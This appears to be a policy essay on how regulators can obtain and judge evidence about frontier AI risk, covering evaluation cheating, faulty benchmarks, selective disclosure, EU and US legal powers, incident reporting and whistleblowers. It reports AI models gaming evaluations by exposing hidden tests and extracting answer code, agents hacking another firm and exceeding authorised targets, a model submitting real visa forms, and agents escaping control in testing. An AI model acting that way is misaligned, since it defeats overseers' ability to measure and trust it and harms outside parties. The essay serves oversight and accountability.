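METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested on the same harness. On one task it planted code in its submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests METR would use for grading, and on another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

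| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR can measure reliably |

Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. The longest tasks take a person about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so both higher estimates also extrapolate well beyond anything METR set the model to do.

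METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An official who cited 11.3 hours as proof that the model was below the threshold would be relying on a number that METR does not consider robust. If the official's main worry is whether people can control such models, the cheating is arguably a more important finding than the time horizon. OpenAI's playbook reports that the earlier GPT-5.4 also cheated, and that METR cut its estimate for that model from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating.

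In other cases the problem is the scorer. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from the company's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without any human in the loop. "Leads" is AL4, where the AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

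Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal work records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, and its own models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. Claude might overrate its own part in a project, or miss human work that left no written record. Anthropic could check this fairly cheaply by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and publishing how often the two agreed. The rise since February would also be more convincing if the same version of Claude had rated both months.

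Even a perfect index of this kind would not show how much faster AI is making the research. If tasks that now take up 26% of the work took no time, the other 74% would remain, so research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. Other measures of the same company give very different impressions. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR's later outside assessment estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little effort and one person's gain does not carry over to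 the whole company. METR had already raised this problem in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which cites research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys.

Developers sometimes design the tests they grade their own models on. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but how much the 0% shows depends on the number of runs. Zero in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with about 0.3%. A reader also needs to know whether Astra ran without safeguards too, and whether OpenAI had trained it on similar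 scenarios. The result is weaker evidence if Astra recognised the test, as some models now can.

### Faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model passes a problem if its code passes tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by filtering an older one, and developers widely reported their models' scores on it. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop using the set.

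The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. One problem's tests, for example, required a function name that the problem description never mentioned.

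The 59.4% applies to the 138 difficult problems, not the whole benchmark, and amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. If those were all impossible, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and a model at 80.9% would have solved nearly every solvable problem. But models had solved some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included details from the software's release notes. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the official fix or exact wording for certain problems, so all of them had seen at least part of the benchmark during training. The faulty tests lowered scores and the leaked answers raised them, by amounts that differ from model to model, so a reader cannot simply apply a correction.

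OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the top pass rate had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It later audited that benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Even if only 27.4% were broken, the lower of OpenAI's two counts, a model with an 80.3% pass rate must have passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Some of the tests were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

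A developer that drops a benchmark on which its scores have stalled may be hiding something, but OpenAI's explanation is more credible because it published worked examples from public code, which anyone can check, and admitted that its own recommendation had been wrong. Still, if a legislator had written a SWE-bench score into a law in 2025, the law would have depended on a faulty measure within a year.

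### From the benchmark to the laboratory

Frontier models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Many people infer from this that a chatbot could help a novice make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that inference physically in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to spend eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and the leading chatbots of the time, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone received safety training and a short course on using chatbots, but no instruction in laboratory methods. Participants attempted five tasks that together model the work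 of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The primary outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the chatbot group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from chatbots cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters to chatbots more than doubling them.

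Somebody who thinks the biological risk is exaggerated can cite this as the largest trial of its kind, in which chatbots produced no significant benefit. They can add that both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, and that the chatbot group thought the chatbots were less useful as the weeks went on.

Someone who takes the risk seriously can cite the same paper. The chatbot group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, including cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%), and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, more of its members completed the step. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models are also old by now. GPT-5 arrived more than halfway through the trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate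 of worst-case risk.

Both accounts are accurate, but each omits how little the trial could detect. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group would finish. So few people did that, by their calculation, a trial like theirs had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The null result is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect. The pooled estimate is reasonable evidence against a very large effect for novices with mid-2025 models, although the researchers chose that analysis after the trial. An official could fairly use the paper to reject the claim that a high benchmark score proves a novice is dangerous, but not to conclude that current models are harmless.

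*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may not reflect how much of their AI research companies have automated. It proposes also tracking other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital.

### What silence means

Hong and colleagues published a null result, but a developer might not publish a disappointing one. An official then has to decide what to infer from the lack of a published result.

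The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that outsiders should treat silence as bad news. Suppose five developers run the same safety test, and their models fail it 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of the time. If nobody publishes, a regulator will assume the average, 6%, for each of them. The developers at 2% and 4% look worse than they are, so they publish. The average among the silent ones is now 8%, so the developer at 6% has a reason to publish too. That raises the average to 9%, so the developer at 8% also publishes. Only the developer at 10% stays silent, and the regulator can infer that its result was the worst.

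If this argument applied to frontier AI, governments would hardly need disclosure laws. It assumes that publishing costs nothing, that developers can withhold results but can't falsify them, and that everyone knows the developers have run the test.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens without that last condition. Suppose each developer has an even chance of having run the test. A silent developer may then have no result to publish, in which case the best guess for its failure rate is still 6%. Developers that find 2%, 4% or 6% still publish, but those that find 8% or 10% do better to publish nothing. A careful regulator would put a silent developer's failure rate at about 6.9%, so a developer that knows its rate is 10% can look only slightly worse than average by staying silent.

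If the chance that a developer has run the test rises to 90%, only a developer at 10% stays silent, and the regulator's estimate for a silent developer rises to 8.6%. A government could therefore learn a lot by requiring developers to list the safety tests they have run, even without the results.

Frontier AI is much closer to Dye's case than to Grossman and Milgrom's. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that the most capable models are now the least transparent, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as the size of the training data for several of their largest systems. If silence always counted against a developer, the companies with the best models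 would compete to reveal more.

A company can also have an innocent reason for withholding evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the material was commercially sensitive and might show others how to develop AI faster. This is plausible, but a company with something to hide could give the same explanation, so an outsider can infer little from the redactions either way.

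Partial disclosure can mislead even when every published statement is true. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly described a large gain in research speed from AI, but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a best estimate of just under a twofold speedup in a confidential version and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. Someone who read only the public version would reasonably have assumed a speedup well short of twofold.

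### One pass out of five

A developer can also run a test several times and publish only the best result. Readers can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to estimate how much this weakens the published result as evidence.

In a hypothetical case, officials think before any testing that there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A test flags 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The developer announces that it will run the test once and publish the result, and the model passes.

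Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous, and 40 of those would pass. The other 800 would be safe, and 720 of those would pass. The probability that a model which passed is dangerous is therefore

40 / (40 + 720) = 5.3%

Now suppose that the developer quietly runs the test five times, that the runs are independent, and that it publishes one pass. A dangerous model fails all five runs with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so it passes at least once 67% of the time. That applies to about 134 of the 200 dangerous models. Practically all of the 800 safe models also pass at least once. The probability of danger is now

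134 / (134 + 800) = 14.4%

The published document could be identical in both cases. The more runs a developer can choose from, the less a pass is worth:

| Runs behind the one published pass | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 14.4% |
| 10 | 18.2% |
| 20 | 19.8% |

After 20 runs, officials learn almost nothing from the published pass. The hidden results could be far more informative. If the developer had run the test five times and all four unpublished runs had flagged the model, an official who saw all five results would put the probability of danger at 99.6%.

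Real runs are not fully independent, because a model that gets past a test once will often get past it again in the same way. Choosing among near-identical runs inflates the result less than the table suggests. But developers can also choose among harnesses, effort settings, scoring rules and model versions, which vary more. This can happen without dishonesty. If a test flags a model, staff will probably look for a bug in the test and run it again, but they are less likely to recheck a pass.

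Honest developers lose from this too. If officials think it equally likely that a developer ran the test once or picked from five runs, they should put the probability of danger after a published pass at 10.3%, almost twice what it should be for a developer that ran the test once. Knowing that runs were announced in advance can change a decision. The invented safeguard in the previous section was worth adopting if the probability of harm was above 4%. If danger here means that harm, the government would still have reason to adopt the safeguard after one pre-announced pass. Two independent pre-announced passes would lower the probability to 1.2%, and the government could then do without the safeguard. Two passes picked from a larger number of runs would not justify that decision.

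### Registering tests in advance

Developers can register a test in advance by filing a dated description of it before anyone has seen a result and committing to publish the outcome whatever it is. Officials can then treat a published pass as the test's only run, not one selected from several, and can tell when a result has not been published.

Hong and colleagues, for example, registered the biology trial before the participants started work, and registered their statistical plan before they knew who had been in which group. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the chatbot group did significantly better at cell culture (79.7% to 62.5%). Without a registered primary outcome, the researchers could easily have presented this as the main result. Even with registration, they lowered the standard for success on one task after the study ended, but they did so before learning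 who was in which group and reported the change, so a reader can judge whether it matters.

A useful registration for a frontier model would name the model version, the harness, the budget and the number of runs. It would also specify how evaluators will score cheating and refusals, and which result would count as a warning. METR already does part of this with its standard method for handling cheating. It had that method before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers know it did not choose 11.3 hours from the three estimates because that figure was the most convenient.

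Developers test their models constantly during training, and registering every run would produce paperwork that nobody reads. Registering only the tests that a developer intends to cite in a system card or use in a release decision would be enough. Some test descriptions would be dangerous to publish, such as the details of a test about biological weapons. A developer could file those under seal with a public authority and publish only the date and general subject.

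Rehearsal is harder to prevent. A developer could run a test privately until the model passed, then register the test and run it once more for the record. The result would appear to come from a single run, but it would be little better as evidence than a pass picked from many. A regulator with access to the developer's computing logs could check them for earlier runs. Otherwise, someone outside the company could write the questions and withhold them until the registered date, so that the developer could not rehearse with them.

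## Obtaining information that companies do not publish

A regulator can check a developer's computing logs only if a law gives it access or the developer agrees. The main legal routes in the European Union and the United States are as follows.

| Route | Who gets the information | What they can get | Secrecy | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Documents, answers, access to the model | Officials must protect trade secrets and source code | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
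| California's SB 53 | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | Safety frameworks, release reports, incident reports, risk summaries | Companies may redact what they publish; incident reports are exempt from public records requests | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The public and a new state office | Similar documents, with faster incident reports | Companies may redact what they publish | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
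| Demand from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The FTC | Documents, written answers, sworn testimony | Exempt from freedom-of-information requests | A court order, then contempt of court |
| Lawsuit by a state | The state, the company and the court | Documents and testimony relevant to the claims | A judge may seal evidence; other court filings are public | Court sanctions |

### Europe's power to ask and to test

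The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and puts extra duties on the most capable ones. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that a company has to keep and anything else it needs to check compliance. If the reply is insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and their access can include source code. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, and can also order corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined €1.2 billion.

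The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies and followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One set went to the 30-odd companies and covered copyright and their failure to publish summaries of their training data. The other covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the Commission has not named the companies that received it.

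It is also slightly unclear whether the companies had to answer. The documents were titled "Simple request for information", and in some areas of EU law a company may ignore a simple request as long as it does not send a misleading reply. According to Mondaq, that rule applies to certain AI systems but not to general-purpose models, and a model provider that ignores a request risks the full fine. Article 101 of the Act supports this reading, because it allows a fine for failing to comply with an Article 91 request.

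A bigger uncertainty is whether the Act covers unreleased models. In October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other firms, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. The Act generally excludes testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during testing unless a model escaped the test and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, seems to take a wider view. She says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). On the official's account, the Commission could demand the records of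 a test in which a model escaped and affected the EU market, but perhaps not the records of earlier tests in which this nearly happened.

The AI Office also needs enough experts to judge the replies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

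### State laws and the threat of pre-emption

SB 53 requires large developers to disclose certain information without waiting for a request. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries may be the most useful part of the law, since they can cover models the public has never seen. But the developers write them, and an official who wants the underlying documents has to rely mainly on the attorney general's ordinary investigative powers.

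A company that redacts a published document has to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. New York's RAISE Act has a similar design.

Congress could override both laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced, it would have barred states from placing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a new version that would preserve state laws that offer more protection, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was not public at the end of November.

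President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and in July the FTC sought comment on a statement that federal rules could displace some of them. The order and the FTC statement are not statutes, and Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can pre-empt state law alone. Even if legal pre-emption might fail, political pressure can still stop a state bill. A Utah bill that provided for incident reports and let whistleblowers sue passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called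 His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

### Incidents and near misses

How much officials learn from incident reports depends on what counts as an incident. SB 53, as enacted, requires a report if death or injury results from loss of control of a model or from unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It also requires one if a catastrophic risk materialises, or if a model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. If an AI agent hacked another company without injuring anyone, the incident could therefore fall outside the definition.

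In October 2026 three US agencies published guidance with a much wider definition. It covers any significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. Hoefer (2026) gives an example in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic told a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. The guidance also covers near misses, which could help officials spot recurring failures before one of them does damage. But the guidance is voluntary, and the legal duty still applies only to the narrower definition.

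The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, called disclosure an obligation in October. Its statement did not mention any penalty or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*), so for now the obligation is closer to a request.

Legislators argue mostly about the reporting deadline, but companies can take far longer to detect an incident than to report it. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company noticed in late September. If detection takes 70 days, officials learn of the incident within 85 days under a 15-day deadline and within 73 days under a 72-hour one. The stricter deadline shortens the maximum wait by 12 days, while halving the detection time would shorten it by 35. A useful report therefore has to include both the date of the event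 and the date staff discovered it.

Liability also discourages candid reporting. Hoefer points out that a candid report might explain what failed and what engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. According to Casper and colleagues, lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers because a court may later see the document, so a company that expects lawsuits may never create the evidence. They propose making the documentation compulsory and letting regulators and courts inspect it, so that keeping no record would also be a violation. That should help, although requiring a report is easier than ensuring that it is candid.

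The Trump administration has instead moved towards protecting companies that report incidents. In November task force officials urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months to encourage reporting, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which cites Bloomberg. US aviation has a narrower model. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the event was an accident or a crime. A similar rule for AI would reward companies for reporting while still holding them responsible for harm, whereas a general limit on liability could also weaken their reason to prevent incidents.

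### Employees who speak up

All these powers share a weakness, which is that an official has to know roughly what to ask for. An Article 91 request, for example, must specify the information required. People outside a company can't easily request a memo they don't know exists, but an employee can tell them about it.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The second ground matters because a dangerous practice can be legal. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something alarming, or a contractor who labels data, may have to rely on weaker general laws.

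The EU's general whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has set up a tool for receiving reports. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes three reporting channels, two of which require a name. The Commission keeps case files for ten years after closing them. Someone on a small team might reasonably fear that the details of a report would identify them even without a name. A tip is only one person's account, so officials should use it mainly to decide which documents to request.

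### Investigations and lawsuits

In October 2026 the FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed this but declined to comment further. In each demand, which is more than 50 pages long, the FTC asks for records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also plans to question executives under oath. Its investigators could compare what a company told customers about safety with what its staff wrote to each other at the time, a comparison no system card allows. But the FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, so it may not pursue a serious danger if the company misled nobody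 about it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and that its testing is a public nuisance. His office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

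The complaint has already produced some evidence. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. This is OpenAI's own count as reported by its opponent in court, and the incidents may range from trivial to serious. The count also comes without the number of test runs; 80 incidents in a thousand runs would be alarming, but 80 in a hundred million would be much less so. The state could use discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence, to find out how serious the incidents were and how many tests were run.

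The documents may matter more than the fines. California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000. A court could count violations quite differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices.

Lawsuits are a slow way to get evidence for a decision. The tobacco companies' internal evidence took decades to come out, and a settlement can end a case before much of the evidence is public. Congress may be faster. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey promising a large number of subpoenas. A committee can publish what it obtains, so the public may learn more from it than from the FTC. But committee members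 also have political reasons for choosing which documents to release.

### Fifteen goals as a checklist

Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions against their 15 process measures as of February 2025. The EU had nine of the measures fully in law and five partly. China and South Korea each had three fully and several more partly, while Canada, the UK and the US federal government had only a governance institute. Brazil had enacted none, although a bill its Senate had passed would have covered six at least partly.

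Their comparison did not include California as a separate entry. The last column below applies the same list to California's SB 53, which fully meets five points and partly meets three.

| Goal | Fully in force, February 2025 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance institute | Canada, EU, South Korea, UK, US | No |
| Registration of models | China, EU, South Korea | No |
| Basic facts about each model | EU | Partly |
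| Internal risk assessments | EU, South Korea | Yes |
| Independent risk assessments | None | Partly: developers must disclose any outside role |
| Plans to reduce risks | EU | Yes |
| Monitoring reports after release | EU | No |
| Security measures | EU | Yes |
| Use of computing power | None | No |
| Shutdown procedures | None | No |
| Access to the documents | None | Partly: redacted versions |
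| Comparison with other developers' documents in court | None | No |
| Labels on AI-generated content | China | No |
| Whistleblower protection | China, EU | Yes |
| Incident reports | EU | Yes |

The other main change is in the EU, where the Commission can now enforce the duties on general-purpose models. A "yes" means only that a law contains the measure, which may still have gaps. For example, SB 53 gets full marks in the incident row, though its definition of an incident might not cover the Hugging Face attack.

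The list is still useful for finding omissions. No jurisdiction let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, although that would be cheap and would help a judge decide whether a company had been careless or unlucky. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction required regular reports on how people use a model after release.

### What companies withhold most

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies choose to publish. For the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored developers on 100 indicators, from how a company acquired its training data to how people use its model. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. The average score was 40, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and the use and effects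 of their models after release.

The fall from 58 to 40 probably exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, because the researchers also revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The index also gives credit for disclosure without establishing that the disclosure is true. IBM's score suggests that near-complete transparency is feasible, but IBM is not competing to build the most capable model and has less to lose from being transparent.

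The lack of usage data is probably the easiest of these gaps to narrow, because companies have already built tools to analyse the data. In Clio, which Anthropic described in 2024, a model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The software then groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. *How People Use ChatGPT*, published in 2025 by economists working with OpenAI, used automated classifiers to sort about a million conversations so that no researcher had to read them. The study excluded users who gave their age as under 18, so it is of little use to a legislator deciding on rules for teenagers.

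OpenAI has also published a figure that bears more directly on harm. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. Outsiders can't check this estimate, and OpenAI chose the definition, the classifier and when to publish.

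A regulator could instead fix the categories and have every large developer report the same counts each quarter. Differential privacy can protect users by adding random noise to each count. If one person can change a count by at most 1, adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε guarantees that any published figure is at most e^ε times as likely with that person's data as without it. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, so the figure reveals almost nothing about any individual. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 14, which barely affects a count of 12,000 but makes a count of 5 useless. This is desirable because such a small group might be identifiable.

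Noise does not correct classifier errors, which are a bigger problem for rare events. If 0.15% of users are in crisis and a classifier finds all of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 0.25% of users, and 40% of those will not be in crisis. Developers should therefore also have trained people check a random sample, with users' consent or under strict confidentiality, and report how often these reviewers agree with the classifier. Even then, the counts would not show what happened to users after they closed the chat.

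### Objections to disclosure

Companies object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. This is a good reason not to publish a training method, but a weak reason to hide how many times an agent escaped a test, from which a competitor would learn very little. A company can file material between these extremes confidentially with regulators, as the EU and the FTC allow, but independent scientists then can't check the officials' conclusions. It would help if an official who had read the full document could overrule unjustified redactions.

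A better objection is that a government archive of unfixed weaknesses in every frontier model would be very attractive to thieves, and governments do get hacked. For this reason, Casper and colleagues ask developers to document their security only at a high level. Officials can also read the most sensitive files at the company's offices without taking copies, although they then depend on the company to show them everything.

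The tech industry's main argument is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group's own economist assumed. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't show the cost of a few reports from companies with revenue above $500 million. The group's president, Matt Schruers, argues more modestly that differing state rules fall hardest on small businesses (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is plausible for chatbot or privacy rules, but the heaviest duties in SB 53 don't apply to small businesses. Casper and colleagues add that large developers have already promised to do much of this work voluntarily.

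Some companies also fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. It might, but only if legislators find the information persuasive, and that is hard to object to in a democracy.

I find no easy reply to the complaint that disclosure produces paperwork without insight.

Officials can receive thousands of pages and still not know whether to act, particularly if they asked for everything because they had not decided what they needed. The best protection is to first identify the decision they need to make and the findings that would change it, and then ask only for evidence that bears on it.

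### A sample request

Suppose a developer sells an agent that can act on the open internet, and an earlier model from the same company broke into another firm's systems during a test. The AI Office has to decide whether to seek a suspension of the agent's internet access in the EU. It decides in advance that access can continue if the evidence shows, with 95% confidence, that the agent tries to enter a system without permission in fewer than one session in 10,000. That limit is a judgement about acceptable risk, and it determines how much data the AI Office needs. Its request could read as follows, with the reason for each item.

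1. *The versions of the model and its software on sale in the past six months, with the date of each change.* Otherwise the other answers might describe a different product.
2. *The number of sessions with internet access, and the number in which the agent tried to enter a system without permission.* If there were no such attempts, the company would need about 30,000 sessions to satisfy the rule.
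3. *The results of a trial in which staff plant unauthorised attempts and count how many the monitoring catches.* If it catches only half, the company needs about 60,000 sessions without a recorded attempt.
4. *Every incident and near miss involving these versions, with the dates on which it happened and staff discovered it, and who noticed first.* If outsiders noticed most of them, the count in item 2 is probably too low.
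5. *Full logs of 200 sessions that the AI Office picks at random, half of them from sessions the company flagged.* Officials would read these on the company's premises, with users' names removed, to check the company's labels.
6. *All tests of unauthorised behaviour on these versions, including discarded runs, with the harness, budget and scoring rule for each.* This prevents the company from submitting one pass out of five.
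7. *The share of sessions that need open internet access, by broad type of task, as noisy counts.* This shows what a suspension would cost users, and whether a list of approved websites would serve most of them.
8. *The documents on which managers based the decision to release the agent, including written objections from staff.* These may reveal a risk that the other items miss.
9. *A list of anything withheld from items 1 to 8, with the reason, signed by a senior executive.* The AI Office can then challenge a specific omission, and the company risks a fine if the list is misleading.

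## Having outside evaluators examine a company

Even a signed list of withheld items is of little use unless somebody can check that it is complete. Outside evaluators can sometimes do this. They are non-government organisations, separate from the developer, that test its models or check its safety claims. Some, called embedded evaluators, work inside the developer for a period with access to its internal systems. Inviting evaluators is mostly voluntary, so companies have a large say in what evaluators see and publish.

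### The terms of an examination

An official who reads an outside report should know the scope of the evaluation, how deep the evaluators' access went, who chose the staff they interviewed, how long they had, who paid them, what the company could redact, and whether it could block publication. One bad term can cancel the value of the others. For example, an evaluator who sees everything but can't publish is in effect the company's consultant. Freedom to publish is also of little use if the company showed the evaluator very little.

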